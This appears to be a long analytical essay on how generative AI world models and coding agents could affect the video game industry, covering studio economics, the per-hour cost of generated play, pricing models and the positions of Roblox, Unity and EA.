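In a simple model, thousands of minor games take little money from the leaders. Suppose the second-best-selling game earns half as much as the first, the third a third as much, and so on. Among 20,000 games, the top 300 would collect 60% of all revenue. Adding 10,000 games at the bottom would reduce that to 58%, and the newcomers would share less than 4%. Real sales don't follow this pattern exactly, but the calculation explains how releases can rise by half with little effect on the biggest publishers.

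The pessimists' argument therefore depends on some newcomers making hits. Naavik mentions Astrocade, Bitmagic and other tools that turn a prompt into a game. By early 2026, people had used them to make hundreds of games, but none was a breakout hit. Since then, Roblox's chief executive, David Baszucki, has said that two of the platform's third-quarter hits were "created almost entirely with AI". Roblox is also testing a prompt-to-game tool called Build in four countries, where users have published more than 70,000 games with it. The two hits show that a game made mostly by AI can become popular, but they don't show how often this happens, and both were available to Roblox's 138 million daily users.

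There is no sign yet that the glut has lowered the largest studios' prices. The standard edition of *Grand Theft Auto VI* costs about $80 in the United States, more than the $70 that had been usual for big releases.

### Tools and hits

Take-Two's chief executive, Strauss Zelnick, thinks investors have confused tools with entertainment. He gave his fullest reply in The Game Business' *Google’s Project Genie AI is a great sign of things to come*, a few days after the sell-off, in which Take-Two's shares fell by 12%. "Tools are not entertainment experiences," he said. "Creators use tools to create great entertainment." On this view, making a great game with a world generator still takes skilled creators.

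Zelnick is right that an empty world isn't a game. A believable pawnshop still needs an interesting owner and a reason for the player to rob it. But investors could accept this and still worry about new competitors. Cheap cameras helped talented people with little money compete for viewers. If Zelnick is also right that the creators matter most, a group of them could leave a large studio and use the same tools to build a rival. The success of *Clair Obscur* shows that players will buy an ambitious game from a small studio they have never heard of.

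Zelnick's argument is therefore a good answer to the fear that Google will replace Take-Two, but a weaker answer to the fear that creators with better tools will. He also has an obvious interest in calming his shareholders.

### What becomes scarce when worlds are plentiful

When one ingredient of a product becomes cheap, the ingredients that remain scarce often become more valuable. For games, players' time is one of those scarce ingredients. Spending one minute on the store page of every game released on Steam so far this year would take 493 hours, or more than twelve working weeks. Most people will instead choose a series they know, a game their friends play or one they have seen advertised.

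Van Dreunen doubts that people want to design their own entertainment. He says that streaming viewers already lose patience with choosing a film, and that letting customers design their own trainers failed. The shoe comparison isn't decisive, since millions of people enjoy building in *Minecraft* and Roblox, but even there most players spend their time in places that somebody else made.

Distribution is also hard to copy. In 2018, Epic opened a shop to compete with Steam and had *Fortnite*, one of the world's most popular games, to attract customers. Steve Allison, who runs the shop, told The Game Business that it had between 9% and 12% of the PC market it competes in, and perhaps as little as 5%. Epic lets developers keep all of their first $1 million in revenue there, but Allison said small teams with a surprise hit still go straight to Steam because "that is just all they know". Epic's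 money and *Fortnite* haven't changed that habit in eight years, so a new studio with a cheap world generator is unlikely to build a shop of its own.

An online game's community helps it keep players even when a rival's world is better. Suppose six friends play together every week and each has a 50% chance of wanting to switch to a new game. If they decide independently, the chance that all six want to switch is less than 2%. This is why old games can keep earning money. Take-Two's revenue from *GTA Online*, the multiplayer version of a 2013 game, rose by 27% in the quarter it reported after the sell-off.

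Investors seem to value this more than the sale of any one game. Doug Creutz, an analyst at TD Cowen, thinks the timing and size of the next *GTA Online* matter more to Take-Two's shares than sales of *Grand Theft Auto VI* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *GTA VI's $3.79 billion debut has Zuckerberg joking and Musk laughing*).

These protections are incomplete, since familiar series can decline and unknown games can spread quickly among friends. Allison himself cites *Schedule I*, a drug-dealing game from a tiny developer that became one of Steam's biggest hits of 2025. Scarce attention makes any one newcomer unlikely to have a hit, but with 30,000 attempts a year, a few will succeed.

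### A record-breaking game made by hand

Rockstar Games' *Grand Theft Auto VI Shatters Entertainment Box Office Records* (2026) reports that the game took in $3.79 billion in retail sales worldwide by the end of its first day and sold 32.5 million copies before release. A few hours earlier, the research firm Sensor Tower had estimated $2.36 billion from 24.6 million copies, according to ABC News' *‘Grand Theft Auto VI’ sets record with $3.79B in first-day retail sales* (2026). Even that estimate is almost three times what *Grand Theft Auto V* earned on its first day.

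If shops and console makers take 30% of the $3.79 billion, Take-Two keeps about $2.65 billion, well above the highest common estimate of the game's development cost.

Take-Two CEO Zelnick says generative AI had "zero part" in what Rockstar was building. In The Next Web's *GTA 6 is entirely handcrafted with zero generative AI, Take-Two CEO confirms*, he describes the studio's worlds as handcrafted "building by building, street by street" and says this sets them apart. He seems to mean only what players see and hear, since Take-Two gives its staff ChatGPT and Claude and uses AI for testing.

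Most buyers had paid before they could judge the world, so handcrafting may not explain the record sales. At $80 each, the 32.5 million early copies would account for $2.6 billion, more than two thirds of the first-day total. The first reviews came out only the day before release. The early buyers chose the game because of its name, its trailers and the 13-year wait for a new game in the series.

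Handcrafting could have helped indirectly, by making the earlier games good enough that people trusted the next one. *Grand Theft Auto V*, released in 2013, has sold nearly 235 million copies. But every large studio made its games without generative AI then, including those whose games failed, so handcrafting can't explain why this series did so much better than its rivals.

The game's score of 99 out of 100 on Metacritic is better evidence of quality, because the critics had played it. But the score doesn't show how much the handmade pedestrians contributed compared with the writing, the acting or the enormous budget. Measuring that would require selling similar players a second version of the game, identical except that AI had made the bins and shopfronts. Without such a comparison, the sales can't show whether AI would have helped or hurt the game.

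In 2026, a studio could still make a game's art without generative AI and have the biggest launch in entertainment history, but that may not last. Ben Feder, a former head of Take-Two, has called the game the last blockbuster of its kind from before AI.

### Ubisoft had the worlds and the staff

Van Dreunen notes that the French publisher Ubisoft, by contrast, employs 17,000 people and still struggles, both financially and in making worlds that captivate players. Ubisoft has spent nearly two decades building huge historical settings for *Assassin's Creed*, from Renaissance Florence to ancient Egypt, and few companies have more experience of making open worlds. In 2024, it released *Star Wars Outlaws*, an open-world game based on one of the most famous names in entertainment, and said sales were lower than it had expected.

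Ubisoft is among the studios most able to pay for large worlds, yet it has had troubles, so that ability is not enough to keep a company safe. This weakens the claim that AI threatens large studios by letting everyone else build large worlds. Small teams with Ubisoft's capacity would also have to make people care about the worlds they built.

One company's difficulties don't prove that worlds don't matter, though, because delays, high costs and unpopular design choices can all make a game fail even when players love its setting. Ubisoft might gain more from AI than a healthier rival, because a company with thin profits needs the savings more. At $120,000 each, 17,000 employees would cost about $2 billion a year (Ubisoft probably pays less, since it has many studios in countries with lower wages). Cutting that by 15% would save about $300 million a year, which would give Ubisoft more time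 but wouldn't help it decide what to make next.

### Who gains and who loses

The largest publishers look fairly safe for the next few years. They own the famous series and the online communities, and they can pay for marketing and long delays. *Grand Theft Auto VI* came out about 18 months later than its original internal target. At the earlier estimate of $565 million a year for Rockstar's staff, wages alone for those months would come to nearly $850 million. Income from *GTA Online* let Take-Two absorb a delay that would have bankrupted most studios. The larger but slower danger is losing their best designers, fewer of whom may want to work in a company of thousands if they can make an impressive game with 30 people.

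Mid-sized studios are probably the most exposed. A studio that spends $40 million on a good-looking open world stands out today because small teams can't match it. As AI improves, the studio could lose that advantage without gaining the brands and marketing budgets of larger companies. Van Dreunen expects studios that rely mainly on technical skill to struggle. He adds that most can't afford to develop their own AI tools, so they will buy the same ones as their competitors. A mid-sized studio with a distinctive style is in a better position because it could use cheaper assets to attempt a larger game than it could afford before.

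Small teams can now make games that used to be beyond their reach, but so can their competitors. A two-person studio may finish a game in half the time but have to compete with 50% more games. The typical small developer could easily end up no richer, even if a few become very rich. Players would benefit either way, as long as they can find the good games.

Engine makers face a different risk from the one investors feared in January. Unity's chief executive, Matthew Bromberg, argued that world models would produce material for Unity to build on. In Video Games Chronicle's *Numerous video game company share prices dropped following Google’s Project Genie*, he says Unity's agents could turn a generated video into a rough scene, and developers would then add physics, rules and multiplayer. Tim Sweeney of Epic expects world models and engines to overtake each other repeatedly until they merge.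 Both men have a commercial interest in this view because their companies sell engines, but the technical evidence supports them, since generated worlds still work better when a program keeps track of the facts.

Coding agents may be a greater threat to the companies that license game engines. *Saltline*, the container-port shooter that Claude Fable 5.2 wrote, is a single web page that runs without Unity or Unreal. If an agent can write the engine for a small game, the developer has less reason to license one. Large open worlds are much harder to build this way because they depend on years of work on streaming, console support and tools for big teams.

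Unity's results don't show whether new developers are avoiding its engine. The engine division grew by 8% in a year when Steam releases grew by at least 40%, but many beginners use the free version, and a fall in cloud and hosting revenue reduced the division's growth. Subscriptions, a closer measure of demand for the engine, went up.

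## How could studios earn money from generated worlds?

An extra hour of play in a finished ordinary game costs the studio almost nothing, because the player's console or PC renders the world. A world generated frame by frame usually runs in a data centre, so somebody has to pay for computing during every hour of play. At current prices, an hour of that computing costs far more than players spend per hour on any game.

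### What an hour of generated play costs

A $70 game that someone plays for 50 hours brings in $1.40 an hour before store fees. Courset put the cost of Genie 3 at roughly $100 an hour, about 70 times as much, but gave no source or calculation and didn't say whether the figure was Google's own cost or what a customer would pay.

Google has since set a price for Genie 4. Developers pay $17.50 per million video tokens, according to 凤凰网, and each frame takes 240 tokens. An hour at 24 frames a second therefore costs

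240 × 24 × 3,600 × $17.50 ÷ 1,000,000 ≈ $363

which is 259 times $1.40. Fifty hours would cost about $18,000. Even developers on the highest tier can make only 1,000 requests a day, enough for 33 hours of play among all their customers. If a player closes the browser tab, the charges continue until the developer's program ends the session, so an abandoned two-minute session can cost $12.

The two figures may measure different things, so costs may not have more than tripled since Genie 3. A list price can also be far above what Google spends. Spheron, which rents out AI chips, charges $7.41 an hour for an Nvidia B200, so $363 would rent about 49 of them for an hour. Google uses its own chips, and Particle.news' *Google Launches Project Genie, an Experimental Tool for AI-Built Interactive Worlds* reports that each Genie 3 session had one dedicated chip. If Genie 4 needs only a few, most of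 the price must cover something else, such as idle capacity, research or profit.

Other companies' figures range from cents to hundreds of dollars an hour. Spheron estimates that a minute of generated video costs about $2.69 on a B200, or $161 an hour, and the chip produces only about one frame a second, which is too slow for live play. Odyssey, a start-up that streams interactive video, put its infrastructure cost at $1 to $2 per user-hour in May 2025, but that was for an early preview with much rougher pictures than Genie 4's. Decart, the company behind the imitation *Minecraft*, says its software cuts the cost of generating video from hundreds of dollars an hour to cents, according to Contrary Research. If Decart can do that at Genie 4's quality, the cost problem is nearly solved, but Decart sells efficiency and so has an incentive to quote its best case.

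Higher resolution and frame rates would raise the cost again. A 4K picture has nine times as many pixels as Genie 4's, and 60 frames a second is 2.5 times its frame rate. If the number of tokens rose in proportion, Genie 4 would need about 130,000 a second, in line with World Labs' estimate of over 100,000. At Google's price, that would cost about $8,200 an hour.

### How far the cost would have to fall

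The fall needed depends on how much players pay per hour. The table's Roblox row uses the company's results for the third quarter of 2025, when players spent $1.92 billion and played for 39.6 billion hours. The other rows are invented but realistic examples.

| Way of charging | Example | Revenue per hour | Fall needed from $100 | Fall needed from $363 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment by use | $5 an hour | $5.00 | 20-fold | 73-fold |
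| One-off sale | $70 for 50 hours | $1.40 | 71-fold | 259-fold |
| Subscription | $15 a month for 20 hours | $0.75 | 133-fold | 484-fold |
| Sale plus live service | $100 for 150 hours | $0.67 | 150-fold | 544-fold |
| Free platform | Roblox | $0.05 | About 2,100-fold | About 7,500-fold |

Even after these falls, computing would use up all the revenue, leaving nothing for the store or the developers. To spend only a fifth of its revenue on computing, a studio would need computing costs to fall by a further factor of five.

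If Genie 4's price halved every year, it would reach $1.40 an hour in eight years and 5 cents an hour in thirteen. If it fell tenfold every year, it would reach those prices in about two and a half years and four years, respectively. Prices for AI text have at times fallen that fast, but nobody has tracked prices for playable video long enough to know which rate is realistic.

In the text game *AI Dungeon*, a language model writes the story as people play, so its costs "scale with engagement", in the words of NVIDIA's *Leading Inference Providers Achieve Lowest Token Cost With Open Source Models*. The game's AI supplier halved the cost of running a large model, from 20 cents per million tokens to 10, by moving to newer Nvidia chips. A less precise number format then cut the cost to 5 cents, a fourfold reduction in total. Genie 4 would need four reductions of that size to reach $1.40 an hour.

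Generated text is already affordable, though. At 10 cents per million tokens, a player who used a million tokens an hour would cost the studio 10 cents an hour. Genie 4 uses 21 million video tokens an hour, and each costs 175 times as much as a text token. Studios can therefore afford unscripted dialogue long before scenery generated in real time.

### Running the model on the player's machine

A studio avoids the hourly bill if the model runs on the player's own hardware. The player then pays for the electricity, which comes to about 10 cents an hour for a PC that draws 500 watts, at 20 cents per kilowatt-hour. Krafton's AI teammate in *PUBG* works this way. According to the news items published with Courset's essay, Nvidia now offers developers small speech and dialogue models that run on its gaming graphics cards, including one that converses in 201 languages.

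Some players' machines also generate images already. Nvidia's DLSS 4.5 can use a neural network on the graphics card to produce five of every six frames. The game engine draws the sixth and keeps track of the world, so the network only has to fill in a few hundredths of a second at a time. The chip designer Arm is bringing similar methods to phones.

Generating the whole world locally is much harder. In January 2026 Overworld, a start-up, released a small world model that could run in real time on Nvidia's most expensive gaming card, but few players own one, so a game that needed it would have a tiny market. A version for ordinary machines would need a smaller network, which would produce worse pictures. Over the next few years, local models are therefore more promising for voices and visual effects than for complete worlds.

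### Who pays, and who carries the risk

| Way of charging | Who pays | Who bears the computing cost | Who keeps the revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-off sale | Every buyer, once | Studio, for as long as people play | Studio, after the shop's commission |
| Live service | Players who buy extras | Studio | Studio, after commission |
| Subscription | Every member, each month | Whoever runs the service | The service, which may pay studios a share |
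| Payment by use | Players, in proportion to use | Players, through the price | Studio and its AI supplier |
| User-generated content platform | Players who buy its currency | Platform | Platform, creators and app stores |

A one-off sale suits generated worlds poorly because the studio pays for every hour of play. Suppose generated play costs $1.50 an hour, the middle of Odyssey's range, and the studio keeps $49 of a $70 sale. It makes money on anyone who stops within 32 hours, but a fan who plays for 300 hours costs it $450. Studios normally want their most devoted players to stay, since those players recommend the game and buy the sequel, but here they would be the most expensive customers. The studio would also have to keep paying for years after sales dwindled, or switch off a game that people had bought.

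Subscriptions spread this risk, because people who play little pay for those who play a lot. If a studio keeps $10.50 of a $15 monthly fee, it can afford an average of seven hours per member at $1.50 an hour. Project Genie came with a Google plan costing $250 a month, according to Gizmodo's *Google's Project Genie Is Not for You*. At Genie 4's developer price, $250 buys 41 minutes. The plan also includes Google's other AI services, and short sessions limit heavy use. Runway's *Introducing GWM Worlds 2* (2026) describes a rival world model whose sessions have no preset length, which is better for players but makes an unlimited subscription riskier to sell.

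Charging players by use covers the studio's generation costs, but players might hurry through a town if every minute cost them money. This pricing suits things that the model generates only once. For example, a player could pay $2 to have a pawnshop's interior redesigned as a nightclub. The engine would store the result, so the studio wouldn't have to pay to generate the room again.

A live service can use the same method on a larger scale. The studio generates new districts and missions during development, checks them, and sends them to everyone as ordinary assets. Suppose players spend $5 a month and 10% of them leave each month. The average player stays for 10 months and spends $50. If faster updates cut the monthly loss to 8%, the average stay rises to 12.5 months and spending to $62.50, a gain of 25% with no hourly inference cost. But more frequent updates may not keep players if the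 new missions feel like the old ones.

Of these options, faster updates look the most practical for a large studio today. World Labs' *Announcing the World API* (2026) describes a service that lets a developer's program request 3D worlds that can be exported. If a studio spent $100,000 generating and repairing a district and a million people played in it, the district would cost 10 cents per player, however long they played.

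### Roblox pays for the computing and shares the revenue

Players build most of the games on Roblox. Other players buy items in those games with a virtual currency called Robux, and Roblox takes a share. The company therefore gains from tools that help creators make popular games faster, even if it gives those tools away.

Roblox's model Cube 3D produced 1.8 million assets between March 2025 and February 2026, according to Outlook Respawn's *Cube 3D Powers Roblox’s New 4D Interactive Object Tools* (2026). Roblox then opened a test of what it calls 4D creation, which turns a text prompt into an object that both looks right and works. It also previewed "real-time dreaming", in which prompts generate a world as the player watches.

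Making objects is cheap. If each of the 1.8 million assets took 30 seconds on one chip, the time Meta's AssetGen takes, they would take 15,000 hours in total. At Spheron's price of $4.84 an hour for an Nvidia H200, that would cost about $73,000, the same as 200 hours of Genie 4.

In April, Roblox (2026) described Roblox Reality, a hybrid in which its engine stores the world and a video model adds realistic textures, light and movement. Drawing games live is the expensive part of this plan. The engine would decide where a racing car is, for example, and the model would add the water streaming along its windscreen. Players don't all need to see the same drops, so the model can generate them as it goes. Roblox's engineers compare video models without an engine to "guided dreams". Roblox has an interest in this view because it has an engine, but the view also fits the test results.

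Roblox bought Morpheus AI in June to make generated worlds fast enough to play. Morpheus's founder, Xun Huang, invented Self Forcing, a way of training a video network on its own output. According to Roblox (2026), the method turns slow offline video models into interactive ones. The founders of two other world-model companies, Dynamics Lab and Lucid AI, had already joined Roblox in late 2025. PocketGamer.biz's *Roblox strengthens AI ambitions with Morpheus AI acquisition and founder hires* (2026) lists the price of Morpheus as undisclosed, so outsiders can't judge whether Roblox got a good deal.

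In April, Roblox's video model didn't yet run in real time. Roblox promised an early version by the end of 2026 or early 2027 and was aiming for 2K resolution at 60 frames a second. By June it had raised the resolution target to 4K. It plans to run the model on H200- or B200-class chips near the players, but says it has to bring down the "high compute cost" before it can serve millions of people.

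At 5 cents of revenue per player per hour, 100 players would have to share one rented H200 to cover its rent, with nothing left for creators. Roblox has had more than 45 million people online at once. If 1% of them used the feature and each needed a chip, the rent would be $2.2 million an hour. Owning the chips would be cheaper than renting them, but not a hundred times cheaper. Roblox could limit the feature to paying members or to games where people spend unusually large amounts.

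Creators get a fairly small share of what players spend. On Roblox's website in 2025, $10 bought about 1,000 Robux. A creator who sold an item for 1,000 Robux kept 700 and could exchange them for $2.66 at the rate Roblox set that September. Roblox paid creators a total of $428 million in the third quarter of 2025, or 22% of what players spent. The rest went to app stores, servers, safety work, staff and Roblox itself.

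Roblox Reality would move some costs from creators to the platform. A creator could build a plain racetrack and let the model make the asphalt look realistic, while Roblox paid to run the model every time someone raced. Courset thinks this could let Roblox compete more directly with AAA games. But Roblox would then have a reason to keep more of the revenue, and it didn't explain in its April announcement how it would divide the extra cost. Creators who come to depend on the model would have little power to object, since they couldn't use it on another platform.

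### Selling recordings of play

Studios and game platforms have a great deal of the recorded play that world models learn from, and AI companies will pay for it.

General Intuition is the clearest case of a company raising money on the strength of gameplay clips. It grew out of Medal, an app for recording and sharing them. According to Courset, Medal collects about two billion clips a year from ten million monthly users, across tens of thousands of games, and General Intuition raised $134 million because of that library. OpenAI reportedly offered $500 million for Medal in late 2024. General Intuition said in 2025 that it didn't want to compete with game developers, and named search-and-rescue drones as an early use for its AI agents.

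Studios own the art in the game clips, but Medal has the recordings. Studios can sell better data than these recordings, because their engines can save the exact position of every object and information that isn't visible on screen. Courset mentions Origin Lab, a marketplace for game data whose owners have agreed to its use in training.

The income would probably be modest. Dividing OpenAI's reported offer by a year's clips gives 25 cents per clip. At that price, a game that accounted for 1% of the clips would earn $5 million, or 2.5% of a $200 million budget. This estimate is high because the offer was for a whole company with years of stored clips and millions of users. Better data could sell for more, and a studio can license the same recordings to several buyers. The studio also has to consider what those buyers will build, because a model trained on thousands of hours of one game may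 learn to imitate it.

### How engine makers charge for AI

Epic and Unity earn money from their engines in different ways, so AI affects them differently. Epic takes a 5% royalty on a game's revenue above $1 million, so its share stays the same if AI lets three people make a hit that once needed thirty.

Unity mainly charges professional studios for each person who uses its engine, about $2,200 a year in 2025. A studio that shrinks from 40 users to 30 pays $22,000 less a year. Charging teams for AI by how much they use would make up for the lost subscriptions. When Unity launched its AI tools in 2025, it measured their use in points, which it gave away during testing. Developers can budget for usage charges because they end when the game is finished.

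Developers are much less willing to accept charges that grow with the number of players. In September 2023, Unity announced a fee of up to 20 cents each time someone installed a game. Developers protested that a free game could become popular and bankrupt them, and Unity dropped the fee a year later. Live generation creates the same danger on a larger scale, since 20 cents pays for two seconds of Genie 4.

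### What Electronic Arts' buyers need from AI

The buyers of Electronic Arts are counting on AI to cut costs and raise profits significantly, according to the Financial Times, rather than on a new way to charge players. In September 2025, Saudi Arabia's Public Investment Fund and the investment firms Silver Lake and Affinity Partners agreed to buy the company for $55 billion. They planned to borrow $20 billion, including $18 billion when the deal closed.

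At an assumed rate of 7%, interest on $18 billion is $1.26 billion a year. EA spent about $2.6 billion on research and development, which includes making its games, in the financial year ending in March 2025. In the earlier example, halving the cost of assets saved 15% of the budget. The same percentage would save EA about $390 million a year, less than a third of the interest. AI would have to cut development spending almost in half to cover all the interest, and no measured result comes close to supporting a cut that large.

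EA can cover the interest on its debt without savings from AI. Its operations brought in about $2.1 billion of cash that year, roughly $800 million more than the interest. But interest is due every year, which leaves EA less money to try out tools that may take years to pay off. A studio without debt could let its artists test a generator on one game and wait to see whether it helped, while EA has more reason to budget for savings it hasn't yet made.

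Extra sales could help as much as lower costs. EA earns about $7.5 billion a year, nearly three quarters of it from live services such as the player cards in its football games. If AI helped EA update these services more often and total revenue rose by 5%, EA would bring in about $370 million more a year before commissions, nearly as much as it would save from the 15% cut in development spending. EA could generate the new content once, without running a world model while people play.
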